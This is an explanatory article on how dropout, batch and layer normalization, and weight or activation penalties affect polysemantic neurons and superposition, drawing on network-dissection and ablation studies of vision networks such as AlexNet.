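# How dropout, normalization and other regularization affect neuron polysemanticity

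## What is a polysemantic neuron, and what do dropout and normalization do to a network?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, one for each neuron, or unit. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a map of numbers called a channel, which counts as one neuron. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties of the input, and monosemantic if it responds to only one.

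Polysemantic neurons are a nuisance for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, because the obvious way to read a network is neuron by neuron. Sometimes that works. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to neurons in the vision network InceptionV1 that detect curves, but they add that clean neurons seem rare in large language models. A post titled *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives a figure for the language model GPT-2. When the larger model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for its 307,000 or so neurons, only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity. (A poor explanation does not prove polysemanticity, since a neuron may follow a single pattern that is hard to put briefly.)

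How polysemantic a network's neurons become depends partly on the data and the network's size, and perhaps also on the training procedure. Most training procedures include some regularization, which helps the network do well on new inputs, and many include normalization, which rescales activations to make training faster and steadier. These methods act directly on neurons or their weights, so any of them could change what a single neuron represents.

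### Features, directions and neuron axes

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "dog head" or "text in French". The field has no sharper definition that everyone accepts, so any count of features is also imprecise. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and lean towards the one that says a feature is, roughly, a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron.

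Most work on the subject assumes that features correspond to directions in a space with one axis per neuron. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $W_i$, the layer's activations are the sum

$$h = f_1 W_1 + f_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Nothing in this sum makes the neuron axes special. Multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix and undoing the multiplication in the next layer's weights changes what every coordinate means but leaves the network's behavior the same, so there is little point in asking what one coordinate in such a layer represents. Activation functions can make the axes special. The commonly used ReLU, for example, replaces negative values with zero separately for each neuron, so rotating the activations before the ReLU changes the output. A layer has a privileged basis when its architecture or training makes the axes special in this way, and features may then tend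 to line up with the axes or avoid them.

Some evidence supports the training part of that definition. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to, has no activation function, so its coordinates should be arbitrary, but in trained models they are not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally attributed this to the optimizer Adam, which scales each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's past gradients. They ruled out layer normalization and finite-precision arithmetic as the source. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the residual stream of a small model (12 million parameters) had no privileged basis when the model was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam, so the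 choice of optimizer can determine whether the axes are meaningful even when the architecture stays the same.

Superposition is different from alignment with the axes. A layer is in superposition when it stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. Some neurons must then serve several features, so superposition always produces polysemantic neurons. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, but according to the post on polysemanticity and superposition, researchers and grantmakers often conflate the two.

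### Four tiny codes

Very small examples are enough to distinguish these properties. In each one, feature strengths range from 0 to 1, and we write down what each neuron represents.

| Code | What the neurons carry | Polysemantic neurons? | Every feature readable after losing any one neuron? | Superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: two features, two neurons | $f_1$ and $f_2$ | No | No | No |
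| Rotated: the plain code turned by 45 degrees | $(f_1-f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | Yes | No | No |
| Copied: two features, four neurons | $f_1$, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_2$ | No | Yes | No |
| Triangle: three features at 120 degrees, two neurons | $f_1-\tfrac{1}{2}f_2-\tfrac{1}{2}f_3$ and $\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}(f_2-f_3)$ | Yes | No | Yes |

In the rotated code, both neurons respond to both features, so someone who inspected either neuron alone would call it polysemantic. Both features can still be recovered exactly, up to a constant factor, because their directions are at right angles. The sum of the two neurons gives $f_1$ and their difference gives $f_2$. This is a mixed code, where single neurons carry combinations of features, without superposition. It is also not redundant, because removing the neuron that holds the difference leaves only $f_1+f_2$.

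A ReLU interferes with the rotated code because the first neuron has to go negative whenever $f_2$ exceeds $f_1$. A network with biases (constants added to each neuron) can still use the code. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks, when given biases, learned positive ones, which pushed the neurons into the range where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged.

Sometimes a neuron mixes features because the task involves combining them. A network with one layer of ReLU neurons can approximate the product of two numbers using the identity $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$, and its neurons then respond to $x+y$ and $x-y$. The same post gives this example and concedes that one could call the sum and the difference the real features. It does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and it says superposition probably accounts for a substantial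 share of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

The copied code is redundant because either copy of $f_1$ is enough if the other is missing. It is also monosemantic, since no neuron carries more than one feature, but it needs twice as many neurons.

We can read the triangle code by projecting the activations onto each of the three feature directions and then applying a ReLU. When only $f_1$ is fully on, the projections are 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the reading is exact. When $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both fully on, each is read at half its strength. When all three are fully on, the directions cancel and the activations are zero. The code therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely active together.

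Rotating the whole triangle by any angle would change how much of each feature falls on each neuron, but the features would stay 120 degrees apart and the layer would still store all three.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off neurons at random during training. For each training example, every neuron in the layer drops out with probability $p$, the dropout rate, independently of the others:

$$\tilde h_j = \frac{r_j}{1-p}\,h_j, \qquad r_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

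Dividing by $1-p$ scales up the surviving neurons so that the average of $\tilde h_j$ stays equal to $h_j$. At test time all neurons stay on and need no correction. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) use $p$ for the probability of keeping a neuron, not dropping it, and their original method shrinks the weights at test time instead of scaling up neurons during training. They describe the two methods as equivalent if the learning rate and initial weights are adjusted.

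Dropout can be seen as noise that multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$. Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance gave about the same test error as switching neurons off, and slightly lower error on one benchmark, so setting activations to exactly zero may not be essential.

Srivastava and colleagues wanted dropout to break up co-adaptation, in which neurons come to depend on particular other neurons to fix their mistakes. Because dropout can remove any neuron during training, each one has to be useful alongside many different sets of other neurons. They compared two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, one trained with dropout and one without. Each had 256 ReLU neurons and was trained on handwritten digits, and their test errors were similar. Without dropout, no single hidden neuron seemed to detect anything meaningful.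 With half the neurons dropped at each step, the neurons seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots, and the average activation fell from about 2.0 to 0.7. This is limited evidence that dropout makes neurons less polysemantic, because the researchers judged the pictures by eye, used networks with a single hidden layer, and did not count how many features each neuron responded to.

There is also a reason to expect dropout to encourage polysemantic neurons. At a dropout rate of one half, a network that represents each feature with one neuron loses a given feature in half of the training steps, while a network that copies each feature to two neurons loses it in only a quarter, so dropout favors redundancy. Srivastava and colleagues anticipated this and called copying a poor solution, for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it through a noisy channel. Better channel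 codes exist, and they need not limit each neuron to one feature.

Convolutional networks need some care. Ordinary dropout there zeroes single positions in a channel's map, and neighbouring positions in a natural image carry nearly the same information. Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, found that this mostly lengthened training and did not prevent overfitting: the gradient that one dropped position fails to supply arrives anyway through its neighbour. Their remedy, channel dropout (they named it SpatialDropout), makes one random draw per channel and applies it at every position:

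$$\tilde h_{c,x,y} = \frac{r_c}{1-p}\,h_{c,x,y}$$

Since a channel counts as one neuron here, only channel dropout removes a whole neuron. *Don't ignore Dropout in Fully Convolutional Networks* (2019) justifies channel dropout by arguing that each channel in principle marks one feature, so dropping channels makes later layers learn to do without any given feature. It also notes that a channel may detect different features at different locations. In that case, dropping the channel removes several features at once, or part of each.

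### Batch normalization and layer normalization

Batch normalization puts each neuron on a common scale. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, take the values $x_j$ that neuron $j$ receives across a mini-batch, the handful of examples processed in one training step, and compute their mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$. Then

$$\hat x_j = \frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y_j = \gamma_j \hat x_j + \beta_j$$

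where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. The network learns the gain $\gamma_j$ and the shift $\beta_j$, and can use them to restore the original scale if that serves the task. In a convolutional layer the mean and variance run over all positions as well as all examples, with one gain and one shift per channel. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics, and the operation reduces to a constant rescaling and shift of each neuron.

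Ioffe and Szegedy first considered full whitening, which would also remove the correlations between neurons. But whitening requires multiplying the activations by a matrix that mixes them, and they judged that this would take too much computation. Batch normalization instead normalizes each neuron separately. Rotating a layer's activations before batch normalization generally gives a different result from rotating them afterwards, so batch normalization can also make the neuron axes special.

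Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, swapped the roles of examples and neurons. For a single input, the mean and variance run over all $H$ neurons of the layer:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} x_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}(x_j-\mu)^2, \qquad y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_j$$

Layer normalization performs the same computation in training and at test time and does not depend on the other examples, which suits text of varying length. It is also less tied to the neuron axes. Subtracting $\mu$ removes the one direction in which all neurons are equal, and dividing by $\sigma$ scales all remaining directions equally, so only the learned gains treat neurons individually.

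The two methods also discard different information. Batch normalization cancels any rescaling of a single neuron's incoming weights, whereas layer normalization cancels only a rescaling of the whole weight matrix. Layer normalization also cancels the overall size of each input's activations, so features keep their relative strengths but lose their absolute strength. Ioffe and Szegedy had criticized earlier methods that normalize one example at a time for this loss.

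Batch normalization also adds noise, because the output for one image depends on which other images share its mini-batch. Ioffe and Szegedy credit this noise with a regularizing effect. When they added batch normalization to an image classifier, they also removed dropout, cut the L2 penalty by a factor of five and raised the learning rate. Comparing the neurons of such a network with those of an older one therefore means comparing several training choices at once. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), researchers still debate why batch normalization helps training.

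### Penalties on weights and activations

An L2 penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$ to the loss, where the $\theta_i$ are the network's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Under plain SGD with learning rate $\alpha$, each step becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta - \alpha \nabla f(\theta)$$

with $f$ the loss before the penalty. Every weight shrinks by the same fraction per step, hence the name weight decay. People use the two names interchangeably, but Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that they part ways under Adam. Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than they should. Their variant AdamW applies the shrinkage separately. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) lists SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over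 into the next, as another case where the equivalence fails.

An L1 penalty uses absolute values instead, adding $\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|$ for weights or $\lambda\sum_j|h_j|$ for activations. It tends to drive small values to exactly zero, so it is the standard tool for sparsity.

The plain tiny code has weights 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the rotated one has four weights of size $1/\sqrt{2}$. The squares sum to 2 in both cases, so the rotation doesn't change an L2 penalty. The absolute values sum to 2 for the plain code and about 2.8 for the rotated one, so an L1 penalty on the weights pulls features towards the axes.

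The effect of an L1 penalty on activations depends on the data. When one feature is fully on, the penalty is 1 for the plain code and about 1.4 for the rotated code. When both are fully on, the rotated code has the lower penalty, about 1.4 compared with 2 for the plain code. Elhage and colleagues list an L1 penalty on hidden-layer activations as one way to create a privileged basis, but this arithmetic suggests that it pulls features onto the axes only if they rarely occur together.

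Weight penalties also interact with normalization. When batch normalization follows a layer, shrinking a neuron's incoming weights does not change its normalized output, but Ioffe and Szegedy calculated that it enlarges the gradients on those weights. Weight decay in such a layer therefore works largely by changing the effective size of the training steps.

### Counting features in a real network

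In a tiny code one can see how many features there are. In a trained network nobody knows the list in advance, and the usual way to estimate it is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, wider network that takes a layer's activations $x$, turns them into a long code $z$ that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds $x$ as a sum of learned directions $d_i$. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a simple version:

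$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b), \qquad x' = \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x-x'\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a candidate feature. The method computes an entropy-based count of "effective features" from how much the layer uses each direction. The directions don't have to line up with any neuron, so the method can in principle recover the features of both a rotated code and a triangle code.

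Inspecting neurons one at a time cannot distinguish those two cases. Suppose a layer starts with the plain code, and after a change in the training recipe both of its neurons respond to several features. The change may have turned the same two features away from the axes, made room for a third feature, or done both. The question is which of these effects dropout, normalization and the various penalties cause, and under what conditions.

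## How many interpretable units does a vision network keep under batch normalization and dropout?

Early evidence on this question comes from image classifiers, because researchers can compare what a unit responds to with pictures that people have already labelled. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) turned this comparison into a score and applied it to networks trained with and without dropout and batch normalization. Its main test case was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8), in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Most of the experiments count interpretable units among the 256 channels of conv5.

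### How network dissection scores a unit

Bau and colleagues merged five labelled image datasets into one, called Broden, with 1,197 labels for objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colors. Most labels mark exact pixels, so a street photograph comes with a record of which pixels belong to a bus. Texture and scene labels cover whole images. Scoring a unit $k$ takes five steps:

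1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position of its map.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. Each unit gets its own threshold, so units with generally large activations have no advantage.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels where it reaches $T_k$. These pixels are the unit's mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$.
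4. Compare the mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that carry label $c$, by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together (intersection over union, or IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Call the unit a detector for $c$ if the score exceeds 0.04. If several labels pass, keep only the one with the highest score.

The number reported for a layer is usually its unique detectors, which are the different labels that at least one unit detects. Ten units that all detect dogs add only one to this count.

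A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the unit's mask and the labelled area are equally large, only about 8% of each has to overlap. The cut-off is still well above chance, since two unrelated masks that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025. The best units score much higher. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the same study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found bus and airplane detectors with scores above 0.25. According to both versions, moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank.

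The dissection labels agree fairly well with human judgment in late layers. Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated a unit and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They tested only units that people had already found interpretable, which included 194 of the 256 units in conv5. Raters accepted 71% of the dissection labels in that layer, compared with 91% of the labels that other people had written. In conv1, they accepted only 37%, compared with 82%, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early layers detect.

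This score does not measure polysemanticity, although people often use it as a stand-in. A polysemantic unit can pass because the method uses only the strongest 0.5% of activations and keeps only one label. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues loosened the activation threshold, one unit labeled a painting detector and another labeled a horse detector both turned out to respond to the color brown. A monosemantic unit can fail if Broden has no label for its concept, such as the corner of a room, or only a broader one. For example, a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would score badly on "chair". *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives examples of such failures among learned directions in a layer, many of which scored below 0.04 but still picked out a single concept.

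Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) raised a stronger objection in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They took the units with the highest dissection scores for "bus" in three networks and tested how well each one distinguished bus photographs from others. The units responded more to buses on average, but they missed many buses and responded to many other things. Among the 60 images that activated a unit most, the share from a single class never reached 75%, an earlier standard for calling a unit an object detector, and for one unit the precision was zero. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct responses, because each photograph had only one class label and a street scene can contain a bus without being labelled as one. Even so, a unit can have a high dissection score and still respond to several different things.

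Comparing two networks with the same architecture and the same labels avoids some of these problems, because Broden is missing the same concepts for both. But if a training method moved units from labelled concepts to equally clean concepts that Broden lacks, the count of interpretable units would fall without any unit becoming more polysemantic.

### What happens when a layer is rotated

Before comparing training methods, Bau and colleagues asked whether individual units were easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that they were not. If that were right, the neuron axes would be arbitrary, and rotating them would leave about as many interpretable directions as before.

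They tested this on conv5 of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. At each position they multiplied the 256 activations by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates the axes but preserves lengths and angles, and then dissected the 256 new coordinates as though they were units. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. With partial rotations, the loss was smaller and grew with the angle.

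The rotation does not reduce accuracy, because the next layer can undo it exactly. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also checked that a network could learn to use rotated features without being given the inverse. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained the fully connected ones from scratch, once on the original features and once on rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original features and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both lost many of their detectors.

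So training had aligned features with the neuron axes in these layers far more than chance would. In terms of the four tiny codes, conv5 was closer to the plain code than to the rotated one, a difference that can't be seen from accuracy.

The rotation in this test removed four fifths of the unique detectors but, as with the triangle code, didn't change how many features the layer stores. So if dropout or batch normalization lowers the count of unique detectors, the features may have turned away from the axes without the layer storing any more of them.

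### Batch normalization and the conflicting counts

To compare training methods, Bau and colleagues started from an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories such as kitchen and coast. They changed one thing at a time. Accuracy here is the share of validation images for which the network ranks the correct category first.

| Variant | Change from the baseline | Accuracy | Interpretable units |
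|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeats | New random starting weights | About 50.0% each | Similar number |
| No dropout | Dropout removed from the fully connected layers | 49.2% | More texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| Batch normalization | Added to every convolutional layer | 50.5% | Markedly fewer |

Both versions of the study show the counts in charts, and the text describes only whether they rose or fell. The repeated training runs suggest that the random starting weights make little difference to the count. But the experiment included only one network with batch normalization and one without dropout, so it doesn't show how much those two counts would vary between runs.

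Bau and colleagues were cautious about batch normalization, writing that it "seems to" decrease interpretability. They guessed that it whitens the activations and so makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training. Later papers often repeat the finding as settled.

One of those papers contains contrary results. In *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021) tried to make units more interpretable by dividing each layer's filters into groups and replacing weight decay with a "block norm", a penalty on the overall size of each group's weights that favors a few important groups. Two optional losses push filters in a group to respond to the same compact region of an image. They followed the 2017 procedure to dissect AlexNets trained on Places365, a related dataset with 365 scene categories. The table gives their counts of unique detectors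 in conv5, with the sum over all five convolutional layers in brackets.

| Regularization | Without batch normalization | With batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 54 (130) | 59 (148) |
| Block norm | 69 (173) | 62 (157) |
| Block norm and both group losses | 75 (185) | 63 (166) |

With ordinary weight decay, which is the closest match to the 2017 experiment, the batch-normalized network had slightly more unique detectors in conv5, more in conv2, conv3 and conv4, and the same number in conv1. With the block norm, the order reversed. Varshneya and colleagues do not discuss this, and their introduction still cites the earlier finding that batch normalization reduces interpretability.

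Their table is weak evidence that batch normalization helps, because they didn't set out to test this. The two weight-decay networks were pretrained models from public collections, and their training may have differed in other ways. Their accuracy was almost equal (51.1% without batch normalization and 51.3% with it). Still, if batch normalization consistently removed many detectors, this comparison should have shown a loss, and it didn't. Whether batch normalization increases or decreases the number of detectors may depend on the rest of the training recipe.

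Zhou, Bau and colleagues found the most unique detectors in ResNet-152, which uses batch normalization throughout, and the fewest in AlexNet. A network with batch normalization can therefore have many detectors, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch normalization. ResNet-152 is also much deeper and has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer, and the researchers warn that the count may favor large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG-16, which has no batch normalization, ranked first.

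### Removing one unit at a time

Dissection compares a unit with human labels, but it doesn't test whether the network relies on that unit. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by deleting units. They set one unit's weights and bias to zero, ran the validation images through the network, and recorded how much accuracy fell for each class.

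Morcos and colleagues found that units strongly tuned to one class matter no more to overall accuracy than other units do. In response, Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed this but argued that overall accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. In one AlexNet trained on scenes, conv5 has a unit that responds to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, large losses on a few of them barely change it.

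To summarize a layer, they took the largest accuracy loss that removing each unit caused in any class (its "max class accuracy drop") and plotted the units from largest drop to smallest. A low, flat curve would mean that no single unit matters much to any class. In conv5 the largest drop was 50%, and more than half of the units had a drop above 10%.

Some class out of 365 will do worse after almost any change, so the damage to the worst-hit class can be misleading on its own. To control for this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues deleted random directions instead of units. Those deletions damaged the worst-hit class less, so the axes of conv5 are special for the network's computation as well as for human interpretation.

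The two methods also agree to some extent. The researchers trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets to predict, from a unit's dissection scores, which class deleting the unit would hurt most. On units from two other AlexNets, it picked the right one of 365 classes 39% of the time.

### Dropout on the measured layer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues then compared three versions of AlexNet trained on scenes. The baseline had dropout on fc6 and fc7, as AlexNet normally does. A second version added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers and reached similar accuracy. The third kept the dropout on fc6 and fc7 and added channel dropout on conv5, which removed half of that layer's channels for each training batch. Its accuracy was 2% lower.

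Batch normalization lowered the curves in every convolutional layer, so deleting the most important unit for a class did less harm than in the baseline. This broadly agrees with the 2017 finding, but it isn't a second count of detectors, because the paper's only dissection result compares the baseline with the channel-dropout network.

Channel dropout had a larger effect. In conv5, deleting any unit did much less damage to its worst-hit class than in the baseline, so information about each class was no longer concentrated in a few units. Dissection also found far fewer interpretable units there. In conv4, one layer earlier, deleting a unit did more damage to its worst-hit class than in the baseline, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe as compensation. Someone who examined only conv5 would overestimate how much dropout had scattered information in the network as a whole.

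The pressure towards redundancy explains why conv4 and conv5 might change in opposite directions. Dropout creates this pressure in conv5, because a network with only one bed detector there would lose it half the time during training. Dropout removes no channels from conv4, so that layer can still keep the evidence for beds in one channel.

### Why the two dropout results are compatible

The two studies put dropout in different places, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Removing dropout reduced the number of object detectors in conv5 in the 2017 study, while adding it greatly reduced the number of interpretable units there in the 2018 study.

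| Network | Dropout on conv5 | Dropout on fc6 and fc7 | Interpretable units in conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-dropout variant (2017) | No | No | More texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the baseline |
| Baseline (2017 and 2018) | No | Yes | Reference |
| Channel-dropout variant (2018) | Yes, 50% of channels | Yes | Far fewer than the baseline |

In the 2017 comparison, dropout removed neurons in the fully connected layers during training but never in conv5, so any pressure to store information redundantly fell on the fully connected neurons. Network dissection could not have detected the effect on those neurons, because they have no map to compare with labelled pixels. The 2017 experiment therefore measured how dropout affects the layer that feeds the dropped neurons, while the 2018 experiment measured the dropped neurons themselves.

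It is less clear why dropout in later layers should favor object detectors in conv5. Each fc6 neuron has to be useful alongside changing sets of other neurons, so perhaps it does better with inputs that already represent whole objects. Neither study tested this. The result also concerns the mix of detectors, since the network trained without dropout had fewer object detectors but more texture detectors, and it comes from only one such network.

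"Trained with dropout" is too vague a description for this purpose, because two networks that fit it could have opposite pressures on the layer an interpretability researcher wants to study.

### Copies or mixtures?

Ablation does little damage to the channel-dropout network, and there are two possible explanations. Conv5 might hold several clean copies of each detector, as in the copied code, or it might spread each feature over units that also carry other features. Either would protect the network against losing a unit.

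Mixing explains the dissection result better than copying does. Zhou, Sun and colleagues report that the number of interpretable units fell. Clean copies of a bed detector would all count as interpretable, so copying alone should not lower that number much. It would lower the number of unique detectors, because copies take up units that could have detected something else. The units might instead have moved to concepts that Broden doesn't label, but it is hard to see why channel dropout would cause this on a large scale.

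Copying does happen in some networks. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained small networks with one hidden layer to sort 500 strings of 500 bits into ten classes. Each class had its own block of ones, and the other bits were random. They looked for hidden neurons that separated one class perfectly, meaning that the neuron's activations for that class never overlapped with its activations for the others. They applied dropout to the hidden layer and trained at least 220 networks at each dropout rate.

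| Dropout rate | Mean number of single-class neurons | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 16.1 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 34.5 | 8.1 |
| 90% | 73.8 | 24.5 |

Here dropout on the measured neurons increased the number of clean units, but only slightly at the 50% rate that Zhou, Sun and colleagues used. With about 74 single-class neurons and only ten classes, many must have been duplicates. Gale, Martin and Bowers argue that duplicates are a sensible defense against dropout. At a dropout rate of 20%, a feature spread over all neurons loses some of its signal at every step. A feature held by one neuron stays intact in 80% of steps, and a second copy preserves it in most of the others.

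The most likely reason for the difference is that conv5 has less room for spare copies of its detectors. A hidden layer that has to distinguish only ten classes can devote seven neurons to each. Conv5 has to distinguish hundreds of kinds of scene with 256 channels, and it appears to be short of space even without dropout. When Bau and colleagues tripled conv5 to 768 channels and removed the fully connected layers, the network had many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy, while a further increase to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few. This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiments differ in other ways too. For instance, Gale, Martin and Bowers found that giving the network one output neuron per class, as AlexNet has, drastically reduced the number of single-class neurons in the hidden layer.

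Measuring copying and mixing separately would help to decide between them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without Broden's fixed vocabulary. The method collects the image patches that most strongly activate a neuron and passes them through CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space according to their meaning. It then computes separate scores for clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy. Copying should raise the redundancy score, and mixing should raise the polysemanticity score.

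Generalizing from one AlexNet with channel dropout on one layer is risky. No published study from 2020 onwards appears to have repeated the Broden counts with and without dropout in the measured layer, let alone with several training runs per setting.

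## Do dropout and batch normalization make networks depend less on single neurons?

If dropout leads a network to store information redundantly, the network should keep working when neurons are removed after training. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* by deleting increasing numbers of neurons. They concluded that dropout protects a network up to about the dropout rate used in training, but not reliably beyond that. Batch normalization made networks more robust and individual neurons less specific to one class. Gale, Martin and Bowers found that their small networks gained single-class neurons under heavy dropout, but they used a much stricter definition of a single-class neuron than Morcos and colleagues did, and a neuron can meet one definition without meeting the other.

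### Deleting neurons one after another

Cumulative ablation sets randomly chosen neurons to zero for every input, adding one neuron at a time while keeping the earlier ones at zero, and measures accuracy after each addition until it falls to chance. The faster accuracy falls, the more the network depends on individual neurons. In convolutional networks, Morcos and colleagues deleted whole channels. They repeated the procedure with ten random orders because the result depends on which neurons are deleted first.

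This method can reveal redundancy that deleting one neuron at a time would miss. If two neurons both detect wheels, deleting either one may do no harm, while deleting both removes the feature.

Morcos and colleagues first used the method to compare networks that memorize with networks that generalize. They trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. To force memorization, they shuffled some or all of the training labels, so a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". A network can learn shuffled labels only by storing individual examples, which should use more of its capacity and leave fewer neurons it can do without.

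Networks trained on shuffled labels lost training accuracy faster as neurons were removed. They were also more sensitive to random noise added to all neurons at once. That noise moves activations in arbitrary directions, so the memorizing networks were fragile in directions other than the neuron axes too.

Networks trained on correct labels also tended to be more robust to ablation when they generalized better. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, the five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. In another set of 192 networks with various training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. These correlations don't show what the networks' neurons represent.

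### Robustness up to the dropout rate and beyond it

Morcos and colleagues argued that dropout should protect a network against ablation only up to a limit, even though both set random neurons to zero. A network with enough capacity can copy each piece of information to several neurons, but training with dropout does not encourage more copies than the dropout rate requires.

To test the limit, Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons each, at dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. At a rate of 20%, each training step removes about 410 neurons from a layer, with a standard deviation of about 18, so nearly every step removes between 17% and 23% of the layer. Training therefore pushes the network to work well with losses in this range, but it never removes as much as 40% of the layer.

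If a network stores three copies of every feature, each in its own neuron, and needs twenty features to make a decision, the copies could protect it at the dropout rate used in training but fail at slightly higher rates.

| Neurons deleted | Chance of losing a given feature | Chance of keeping all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 85% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 58% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 7% |

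At a dropout rate of 10%, a fourth copy would help in only about 2% of training steps. But with half the neurons dropped, the network would almost always lack something it needs.

The networks with shuffled labels roughly followed this pattern, losing little training accuracy up to the dropout rate and starting to lose more soon after it. The networks with correct labels were much more robust past that point, and about equally robust at all three dropout rates. Recognizing digits is easy for a network of this size, so many neurons may carry useful evidence whether or not dropout forces them to.

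The evidence for a limit thus comes mainly from networks that had to memorize. The experiment also compared the three dropout rates but included no matching network trained without dropout, so it doesn't show how much robustness dropout added.

The shape of the curves doesn't prove that the networks made copies either. A redundant mixed code could also survive the amount of damage it was trained with and fail under heavier damage.

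### Batch normalization and the class-selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues tested batch normalization directly by training four CIFAR-10 networks with it and four without. The networks with it were consistently and substantially more robust to cumulative ablation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues similarly found that batch normalization reduces the damage that deleting a single unit does to the worst-hit class.

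To see how the neurons themselves had changed, Morcos and colleagues computed a class-selectivity index for each one. They averaged its activation over the images of each class, took the highest class average $\mu_{\max}$, and compared it with the average over all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

A channel with an average activation of 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of $(9-1)/(9+1)=0.8$. If the averages are 3 and 2, the index is 0.2. The index is 1 for a neuron that responds to only one class and 0 for a neuron whose average is the same for every class.

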